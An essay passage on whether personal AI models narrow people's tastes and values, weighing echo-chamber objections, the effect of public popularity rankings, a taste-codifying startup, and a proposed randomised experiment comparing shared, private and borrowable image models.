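Personal models don't remove the feedback loop either. Qiu and colleagues object that personalising a language model only replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. That is a problem if the worry is that people get stuck in their beliefs, but much less of a problem for diversity, because people stuck in different beliefs still differ. Qiu and colleagues' own formula is also more favourable to personal models than their objection implies. With one person and one AI, the condition is a × b > 1, so at least one side has to give the other's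 belief more weight than its own. In a shared system with 100 people, it is enough for each side to give the other's belief just over a tenth of the weight it gives its own.

Gârbacea accepts that personal models could lock in people's current values or trap them in filter bubbles, where they meet only views like their own. To prevent this, Gârbacea proposes personalising features such as style and tone, keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone, and making sure that people still meet other views. These measures would limit filter bubbles, but they wouldn't stop people from copying one another's models.

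### Fidelity has no leaderboard

The natural way to judge a personal model is by how well it matches its owner. This standard gives no reason to rank one owner's model above another's. If Mara's model predicts her choices 85% of the time and her brother's predicts his 80% of the time, hers is more accurate, but he would have no reason to switch to it, because it would probably predict his choices much worse.

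Companies can still compete on average fidelity, and their customers may all end up with the winning company's format. That would fulfill the first step of the critics' prediction but not the other two. Law schools had no comparable protection, because the formula ranked the schools themselves, not how well each pursued its own mission. If a magazine had rated an activist school on how well it trained activists, the school would have had a reason to stay different.

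The protection disappears when people want something other than a faithful model of their own values. Someone designing a website may care more about impressing visitors than about matching their own taste, and might gladly give up a faithful model for one that other people admire. Borrowing someone else's taste is sometimes sensible, especially for beginners.

The startup Taste Labs hopes to meet this kind of demand. It has raised $18.5 million in seed funding to build "the data and infrastructure layer to give AI models and agents taste", according to *Can you buy taste?* in the newsletter Your Brain on Money. Its founder wants to measure and codify what "great" means in subjective fields, starting with design.

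Your Brain on Money calls the idea stupid, arguing that taste develops slowly through personal experience and can't be extracted from a dataset of things labelled good. The newsletter uses the writer Emily Segal's word "tasteslop" for the likely result, work that combines tasteful-looking things with no understanding of why people found them tasteful. That may be right, but even an excellent standard would reduce diversity if thousands of designers' AI agents followed it, because their work would converge. It would converge less if the company sold many standards, made by people who disagreed, and let designers choose among them without a chart of bestsellers.

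### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody has measured how personal models affect the variety of people's tastes over time, with and without a public ranking. Music Lab suggests how to do it. Researchers could recruit several thousand people who make pictures for pleasure and assign them at random to separate communities, each with one of four arrangements:

- everyone uses the same default image model;
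- everyone has a personal model that nobody else can see;
- everyone has a personal model and can borrow other people's from an unranked list in random order;
- everyone has a personal model and can borrow from a list that shows how popular each one is and puts the most popular first.

Each arrangement would need several communities, because luck partly determines which models become popular in each. Every three months for two years, the researchers would measure how much people's pictures differed from one another. They would also ask people to choose between unfamiliar pictures with the models switched off. If the pictures became more alike but these choices didn't, people would have adopted a similar style but kept their own tastes.

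Critics predict that the ranked communities will become less varied than the unranked ones, while defenders predict that the private models will produce more variety than the shared default. Both could be right, and the effect of ranking would then be a reason to keep popularity charts away from personal models rather than to give up the models. If variety fell just as much with the unranked list, borrowing itself would be the cause, and hiding the charts would help little.

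The same method would work for values, with questions about real decisions instead of pictures, though two years might be too short for values to change. The researchers would also have to make sure participants answered for themselves, or they might have the same problem that made Schaeffer's pilot fail.
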